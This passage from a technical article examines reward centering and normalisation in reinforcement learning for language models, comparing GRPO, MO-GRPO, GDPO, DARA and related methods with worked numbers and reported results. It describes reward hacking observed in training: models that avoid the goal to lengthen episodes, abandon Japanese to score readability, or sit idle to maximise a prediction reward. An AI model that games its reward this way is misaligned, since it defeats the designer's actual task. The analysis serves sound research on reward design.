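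When demonstrations aren't available, the designer has to decide whether ending the episode is good or bad. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) used only negative rewards for a landing task because ending the episode usually meant success. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) makes termination look worse than the learner would otherwise estimate. This suits a robot that falls, but it would make learning worse in the example with the goal on step 20, where the designer wants the episode to end.

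Giving a bonus once instead of on every step stops the agent from accumulating it indefinitely. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that a one-time bonus can still change which behaviour is best.

Practitioners knew about this problem before the recent work on reward centering. *DeepRLHacks*, an attendee's notes on a 2017 lecture by John Schulman, first author of the PPO paper, gives this advice for rewards: "Scale and DON'T shift". The notes explain that shifting "affects agent's will to live". Dividing every reward by the same positive number preserves the ranking of policies, but subtracting the mean reward can reverse it.

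The notes also recommend watching episode length, which can be more informative than the reward. In the example with the goal on step 20, the return would rise from 5.95 toward 10 as the agent learned to avoid the goal, and only the increase in episode length would show the problem.

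## Why sparse rewards can still lose after the mean is removed

Even where subtracting the mean is harmless, it removes only a constant. Trainers often optimise a language model for the sum of several rewards, such as one for format and one for a correct solution. Some of these rewards can shape the policy far more than others, even after the trainer subtracts each one's mean.

### A sum of covariances

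The policy gradient is the average of the reward times the score. Because the score averages zero, this is also the covariance between the two, which measures how strongly they vary together. For a sum of rewards,

∇E[r₁ + r₂ + …] = Cov(r₁, s) + Cov(r₂, s) + …

where s is the score. Adding a constant to a reward doesn't change its covariance with anything, so centering a reward leaves its term as it was. A reward that every response earns contributes nothing, and neither does one that no response earns.

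A rare reward contributes little because it hardly varies. Suppose a reward is either 0 or 1, and a single logit z sets the probability that it is 1, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The slope of p with respect to z is p(1 − p). The table also shows how long a learner takes to reach a 50% success rate if it follows the exact gradient in small steps. Dividing the last column by the step size gives the number of updates.

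| Starting success rate | Slope | Updates to reach 50%, times the step size |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.21 | 3.6 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 13 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 108 |

At a step size of 0.1, the learner needs about 36 updates when it starts at a 30% success rate and about 1,080 when it starts at 1%. It learns more slowly from 1% because the exact gradient is small there, not because of statistical bias. Finite samples slow it further, since at a 1% success rate, 61% of batches of 50 responses contain no success to learn from.

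The slope is highest at a success rate of 50%, where it is 0.25, and falls to 0.0099 at both 1% and 99%. A dense reward therefore has the most influence when the model earns it about half the time, and loses influence as the model learns to earn it more reliably.

The slope also depends on the size of the reward. Suppose the assistant's format reward and solution reward each have a separate logit. The format reward is worth 1 point and 92% of answers earn it, so its slope is 0.074. The solution reward is worth 10 points and 2% of answers earn it, so its slope is 0.196. If a correct solution were also worth 1 point, its slope would be 0.0196, about a quarter of the format reward's.

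Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a related limit for language models. For a single prompt, the length of the expected gradient is at most

6 L γ σ^(2/3)

Here L is the length of the response in tokens, γ measures how strongly the parameters can affect the model's outputs, and σ is the standard deviation of the reward across the model's responses to that prompt. The formula doesn't include the average reward, so the gradient can be close to zero even when the model does badly. For a pass/fail reward, σ^(2/3) falls from 0.63 at a success rate of 50% to 0.21 at 1%. This decline is gentler than in the one-logit example, but the formula gives only an upper limit on the gradient's size.

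The same limit applies to PPO at the start of each round of updates. Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size to recent gradients, doesn't remove the problem because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch. A prompt with nearly equal rewards still contributes little to the update compared with the other prompts.

Razin and colleagues searched seven text-generation datasets for prompts on which the rewards hardly varied, using the older models GPT-2 and T5-base. Three datasets had many such prompts with low rewards, and reinforcement learning improved these prompts much less than the rest. Learning was still very slow in controlled experiments that ruled out poor exploration as the cause. Raising the learning rate, changing the sampling temperature and rewarding entropy were not enough to fix the problem.

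Training on example answers first did help. It directly raises the probability of a given answer, so its gradient doesn't depend on the model already producing good answers. On some datasets, with examples for 1% of the prompts, later reinforcement learning reached 96% of the reward it achieved with examples for all of them.

### Giving each reward its own scale

If one reward has more influence because it varies more, a trainer can divide each reward by its own standard deviation. Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) used a similar method before language models were trained with GRPO. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, they trained one network to play 57 Atari games and noted that games with large or frequent rewards had more effect on its updates.

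The usual fix was to clip the rewards, which changes the task. Suppose an agent can collect either three rewards of 1 or a single reward of 10. Capping every reward at 1 makes the three small rewards the better choice. As Hessel and colleagues point out, an agent with nonnegative clipped rewards learns to maximise how often it is rewarded. Even with clipping, returns are still larger in games where rewards come more often.

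PopArt instead tracks the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the returns in each game. The critic predicts normalised returns, and PopArt adjusts its last layer whenever μ or σ changes so that the unnormalised predictions stay the same. If V is the critic's unnormalised prediction, the actor's effective reward is

(return − μ)/σ − (V − μ)/σ = (return − V)/σ

The mean cancels in the actor's updates, so only the division changes the balance between games. With clipped rewards, PopArt raised the median score from 59.7% to 110.7% of human performance. With the original rewards, whose sizes differ greatly between games, it raised the median from 0.3% to 107.0%.

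GRPO also divides by a standard deviation, but it adds the rewards first and uses the standard deviation of the totals. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, calculate what this does to each reward when the group is very large. If the rewards are uncorrelated, the correlation between a reward and the final advantage is

(standard deviation of that reward) / (standard deviation of the total)

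If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with their sum are 0.20 and 0.98. MO-GRPO normalises each reward separately within the group before adding them, which makes both correlations 0.71.

Summing first doesn't always favour the frequent reward. In the assistant example, the full formula, which includes the small correlation between format and solution, gives 0.98 for the solution reward and 0.23 for the format reward. If both rewards were worth 1 point, it would give 0.49 for the solution and 0.89 for the format.

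Ichihara and colleagues found a clear failure in translation from English to Japanese. They trained models with one reward for accuracy and another for readability, and in the training curves they show, the readability reward varied more. These are the results for a small Llama model, where a GPT-4o-mini judge compared each trained model with the original one:

| Training | Accuracy score | Readability score | Judge's preference over the original |
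|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

The GRPO model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese characters. In one example, it answered with a simplified English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability.

The judge's preferences don't always follow the two rewards. With a Qwen model, MO-GRPO left accuracy at 0.67 and raised readability only from 0.66 to 0.67, yet the judge preferred its translations 88.8% of the time. The translations must have improved in some way that neither reward measures.

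The MO-GRPO bandit experiment is weaker evidence about frequency. Each of 50 arms has an underlying value, and three rewards measure it with noise of standard deviation roughly 10, 1 and 0.1. All three rank the arms in the same order on average, so they don't conflict. MO-GRPO learned faster because it gave the precise rewards as much weight as the noisy one.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, also normalise each reward separately, then normalise the summed advantages across the batch. They emphasise a different fault of summing the rewards before normalising. Suppose a group has two responses and there are two pass/fail rewards. If one response earns neither reward, GRPO gives the two responses advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 whether the other earns one reward or both. Before normalising across the batch, GDPO gives ±0.71 when the better response earns one reward and ±1.41 when it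 earns both.

They add that normalising each reward separately can recover a signal when all responses have the same total reward, as when three responses earn (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other. With equal weights, this example fails because the two sets of normalised rewards are exact opposites and cancel.

In training, GDPO did better than GRPO on most measures. The table gives averages over five runs for tool calling, in which a model has to choose a software function and fill in its arguments, and results on the AIME competition problems for models with a limit of 4,000 tokens per response:

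| Task and model | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, GDPO | Format or length met, GRPO | Format or length met, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 30.2% | 32.8% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5-3B | 39.2% | 40.9% | 81.6% | 82.2% |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 23.1% | 29.4% | 89.2% | 93.5% |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1-7B | 50.2% | 53.1% | 97.9% | 99.8% |

The untrained DeepSeek models scored 29.8% and 55.4% on AIME, but most of their responses exceeded the length limit. GDPO therefore shortened the responses while losing less accuracy than GRPO. On programming tasks with two rewards, its test pass rate was 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points higher than GRPO's. With a third reward for code that runs without errors, the pass rates were nearly equal and GDPO produced fewer errors.

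Normalising each reward separately loses the scale that the designer chose. A solution worth 10 points no longer outweighs a format worth 1 unless the trainer multiplies the normalised advantages by new weights. The expected update is deliberately biased relative to the gradient of the original sum.

GDPO also did not stop models from learning the easier reward first. Under both methods, the 1.5B DeepSeek model earned nearly the maximum length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness fell. Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect on the 7B model, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly loosened the length limit.

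Changing the reward itself worked better. Liu and colleagues gave the length reward only when the answer was correct, so a short wrong answer received no reward. With GDPO, the 7B model's AIME accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong responses rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. This method changes the objective explicitly, so the designer can decide whether the higher accuracy justifies more overlong responses.

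### Counting the groups that vary

Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Make Sparse Rewards Count*, identify an imbalance that remains after separate normalisation. They call a group active for a given reward if that reward takes more than one value among the group's responses. Within an active group, dividing by the standard deviation makes the squared advantages add up to G − 1, where G is the number of responses. Other groups contribute zero. Over a batch of B prompts, the total for a reward is therefore

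B × (share of active groups) × (G − 1)

Zheng and colleagues call this total the reward's advantage energy. For a pass/fail reward with success rate p, the chance that a group is active is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

GDPO normalizes each reward separately within a group of responses to the same prompt, so a pass/fail reward affects the update only when the group contains both successes and failures. With eight responses, the probability of such a mix is 0.99 at a success rate of 50% and 0.077 at 1%. The mean squared advantage from the common reward is therefore nearly 13 times that from the rare one.

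Their method, DARA, multiplies each reward's advantages by

√(largest active share / this reward's active share)

up to a limit of 5. The square root appears because doubling an advantage quadruples its square. In this example the weight is √(0.99/0.077), or about 3.6. A reward with no active groups in the batch keeps a weight of 1, since there is nothing to amplify.

Equal energy doesn't mean equal progress. For a reward that depends on one logit, the average change in the logit can be calculated directly. The table gives this change per response for groups of eight, in units of the step size and before any normalisation across the batch:

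| Method | Success rate of 50% | Success rate of 1% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the group mean | 0.219 | 0.0087 | 25 |
| Also divide by the group's standard deviation | 0.434 | 0.0242 | 18 |
| Also apply DARA's weight | 0.434 | 0.0866 | 5 |

Dividing by the standard deviation helps the rare reward a little, because a lone success in a group of eight gets an advantage of about 2.5. DARA's weight helps it more, but a fivefold gap remains. Zheng and colleagues show that, under a condition on the noise in the scores, energy determines the size of the random fluctuations in the update. The weight multiplies those fluctuations and the useful signal equally, so each rare success counts for more but the estimate is no more reliable.

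DARA has two versions: DARA-Sym, which amplifies all of a rare reward's advantages, and DARA-Asym, which amplifies only the positive ones. In tool calling, the median format reward reached 0.8 after 14 or 15 steps with DARA, 19 with GDPO and 34 with GRPO, so DARA needed up to 26% fewer steps than GDPO. In mathematics, the 7B DeepSeek model reached 99% compliance with the length limit after 50 steps with DARA-Sym, 65% fewer than the 142 it needed with GDPO.

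The larger reduction in steps depends on the threshold. A Qwen3-4B model reached 80% compliance at step 20 with GDPO and with both versions of DARA. On separate test problems, the 7B model first reached 95% at step 50 with DARA and step 70 with GDPO.

The final scores in tool calling were close:

| Model and measure, step 100 | GDPO | DARA-Asym | DARA-Sym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy | 50.4% | 50.6% | 51.2% |
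| Qwen2.5-1.5B, correct format | 97.1% | 97.9% | 97.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy | 53.7% | 53.6% | 54.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, correct format | 96.6% | 96.5% | 97.2% |

The format reward lagged in this task. The untrained 1.5B model almost never used the required format, so it rarely earned this reward at first. The correctness reward runs from −3 to 3 and gives partial credit for the right function name or argument, so responses can differ in it even when none is fully correct. A sparse reward can therefore sometimes reflect a secondary requirement rather than the designer's main goal, and a method that amplifies it can speed up learning of that requirement.

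Another problem is that DARA amplifies a reward the model almost always earns as much as one it rarely earns, because the formula for active groups gives 0.077 at success rates of both 99% and 1%. In the mathematics experiments, the reward with few active groups was length, since the models soon kept nearly all their responses within the limit.

After 50 steps, DARA-Sym reduced the 7B model's overlong responses to 1.1%, compared with 6.8% for GDPO, but its accuracy was 56.0%, compared with 57.5% for GDPO. DARA-Asym did better than GDPO on both measures, with 3.7% overlong responses and 58.3% accuracy. On Qwen3-4B, both versions of DARA were less accurate than GDPO. Zheng and colleagues describe another recent method, SA-MRPO, that weights each reward by how far its average is from the maximum, which would give less weight to rewards already near their maximum.

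Adapting the weight to each batch seems to matter. When Zheng and colleagues fixed the weight on length at 5 for the 1.5B DeepSeek model, overlong responses fell further, from 4.2% to 3.1% with the positive-only version, but accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%.

DARA also helped when the tool-calling task had a third reward, for keeping the written reasoning to 16 words. Adding this reward lowered average format compliance from 97.1% to 94.4% with GDPO, but only from 97.6% to 97.4% with DARA-Sym.

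Sampling more responses per prompt is a simpler way to get more active groups. At a 1% success rate, the share of active groups rises from 3.9% with four responses to 28% with 32. Zheng and colleagues varied the group size while keeping the total at 2,048 responses per step. GDPO learned the format slowly and inconsistently with small groups but reliably with groups of 16 or 32, and DARA learned it faster than GDPO at every size. With a fixed total, larger groups mean fewer prompts per step.

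None of these experiments includes a rare correct solution competing with a frequent format reward. They show that the share of active groups predicts which reward a model learns slowly, but they don't show that DARA would make a model solve problems it almost never solves.

### How division enlarges a small reward

The group's standard deviation can be small because only a minor reward varies. Suppose four attempts at a task all fail, so the main reward is 0 for each, but they also earn small bonuses of 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 and 0. After the trainer subtracts the mean, the effective rewards lie between −0.015 and +0.015. Dividing by the standard deviation, 0.0129, widens that range to between −1.16 and +1.16. Bonuses one-tenth as large would give the same advantages, because the standard deviation would also be one-tenth as large.

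In the assistant example, 85% of groups of eight answers contain no correct solution. In 42% of all groups, no solution is correct but the format varies, so the format reward supplies the whole signal. If the trainer adds the two rewards and subtracts only the group mean, the 15% of groups with a correct solution supply about 97% of the total squared advantages, because a correct solution is worth 10 points. If the trainer also divides by the group's standard deviation, every group whose rewards vary counts equally, and the share from groups with a correct solution falls to 26%.

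In small groups, the division can give most of the influence back to the frequent reward. The formula from Ichihara and colleagues doesn't capture this effect because it assumes very large groups, where both rewards always vary. The effect is a statistical bias caused by the modified update rule, since the division changes the weight of some groups relative to others in the expected update.

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, found a severe case. He trained Qwen3 models with GRPO on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, such as finding an object and putting it somewhere. A completed task earned 10 and a failure 0. At each step the model also predicted simple features of what it would observe next, and the program checked the prediction. The extra reward was

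λ × (accuracy of this prediction − accuracy of the previous one)

with λ usually set to 0.1. As in potential-based shaping, the intermediate terms cancel, so the extra reward adds at most λ to an episode's total. But the usual guarantee doesn't apply, because the potential depends on the policy's own predictions.

Wang's algebra is the same as in the example with four bonuses. If every attempt in a group fails, attempt i earns C + λsᵢ − pᵢ, where C is the shared task reward, sᵢ is the sum of the changes in accuracy, and pᵢ is a penalty for invalid actions. When the λsᵢ terms vary much more than the penalties, the normalised advantage approaches

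(sᵢ − mean of s) / (standard deviation of s)

and λ has disappeared. If the penalties vary much more, the advantage depends on them instead, and λ again has no effect.

The software increased the amplification by normalising over every step of the four attempts, up to about 200 values, instead of over the four totals. A single value can be up to 14 standard deviations from the mean when there are 200 values, but only 1.5 when there are four. In groups where every attempt failed, Wang measured advantages of about ±5 to ±9, compared with about ±0.1 without dividing by the standard deviation.

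He tried λ at 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The largest advantages stayed between ±7.2 and ±9.1 with no trend, and the success rate ended at 0% or 1% each time. The models had learned to stay where nothing unexpected happened. In the collapsed runs, predictions became perfectly accurate and every episode ran to its limit of 50 steps. As success became rarer, more groups contained only failures, which gave the prediction reward more influence.

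Wang then changed one part of the training at a time. These are the success rates of the 4B model, averaged over the last six checks during training:

| Prediction reward | Normalisation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Mean subtracted, then divided | 49.5% |
| Yes | Mean subtracted, then divided | 1.0% |
| Yes | Mean subtracted only | 51.6% |
| None | Mean subtracted only | 52.6% |
| Yes | Divided, all-failure groups removed | 39.6% |
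| Yes | Each reward divided separately | 31.2% |

Removing just the division prevented the collapse. The model did no better than it did without a prediction reward, so the improvement came from the normalisation and not from predicting observations. Separate normalisation also prevented the collapse, because λ then multiplies the advantages after the division and keeps its effect, but the model still did worse than it did without a prediction reward.

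Another control replaced the prediction reward with random values that varied by the same amount. Success fell to 23.4% but didn't collapse. So amplified noise slows learning, but a complete collapse seems to require a reward the policy can learn to control.

Most comparisons in the table use a single random seed and have a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points, so the differences among the three highest results mean little. The collapse is better supported, since it happened in all eleven runs that kept the prediction reward and the ordinary division, across three model sizes and several group sizes. Neither turning off the reward nor removing the division after the collapse restored the lost performance.

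The same reward also failed on WebShop, a simulated online shop that gives partial credit for a purchase. No group of attempts there scored all zeros, but task scores sometimes varied so little that differences in prediction accuracy outweighed them. The problem can therefore arise whenever the main reward is nearly constant, even if some attempts earn credit.

### Reasons to keep the division

The division can also help a model learn from a reward that would otherwise have too little effect. In Liu and colleagues' tool-calling task, the 1.5B model trained using GRPO without the division used the correct format in 0% of its responses, compared with 76.3% for ordinary GRPO, though accuracy was about the same.

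The sizes of the two rewards may explain this. Suppose one of four responses earns 3 for correctness and the others earn −3. Subtracting the mean leaves the best response with an effective reward of 4.5. In another group, all the responses earn the same correctness reward and only one has the right format, which gives it 0.75 after the mean is subtracted. Without division by the standard deviation, the difference in correctness counts six times as much as the difference in format. With it, the best response in each group has an advantage of 1.5. The same amplification ruined Wang's runs, but here the designer wanted the small reward to count.

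Ge and colleagues give a theoretical reason for dividing by the standard deviation of a prompt's rewards. They show that the variance of those rewards estimates the local curvature, or how quickly the gradient changes as the policy moves. Larger steps are safe where curvature is low, so the division acts as a separate step size for each prompt. Under what they call a mild orthogonality assumption, they prove that REINFORCE converges faster with the division than without it.

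Wang argues that this defence fails when a small extra reward accounts for most of the variance. The step may then be the right size for that prompt's own reward but far too large compared with the steps that train the model to complete tasks.

Dividing rewards by their group's standard deviation can also amplify noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats each reward as a true value plus noise. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. If the true values in a group have a standard deviation of 1, division leaves the noise at about 0.1. If their standard deviation is only 0.05, division raises the noise to about 0.89, and most of the advantage is then due to chance.

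They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with scores from a reward model, which are dense and noisy. Removing the division from GRPO raised the model's win rate from 48.7% to 52.6% on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and from 61.1% to 68.1% on a creative-writing test. On math problems, where a program marks each answer right or wrong, the division made little difference.

A trainer can also subtract each group's mean but divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. Bian, Luo and colleagues (2026) did this in *TRiMS* while training models to give shorter answers. They cut off long responses, so successes were rare, and early in training more than half of the groups contained only failures. In a group of 16 responses, dividing by the group's own standard deviation gives a lone success an advantage of 3.75, which was also the largest value they measured. Dividing by the batch's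 standard deviation halved it to 1.88.

Accuracy on AMC competition problems fell below 5% partway through training when advantages were divided by the group's standard deviation, but stayed above 10% when they were divided by the batch's. Rare successes received the largest advantages, so using the batch's standard deviation made training more stable by giving each of them less weight.

Bian and colleagues did not test several competing rewards. If the assistant's trainer used the batch's standard deviation, it would divide every group's advantages by the same number, so groups with a correct solution would keep about 97% of the total squared advantages. But if the batch contained no correct solutions, the standard deviation would come from the format reward alone, and dividing by it would enlarge that reward's advantages again.
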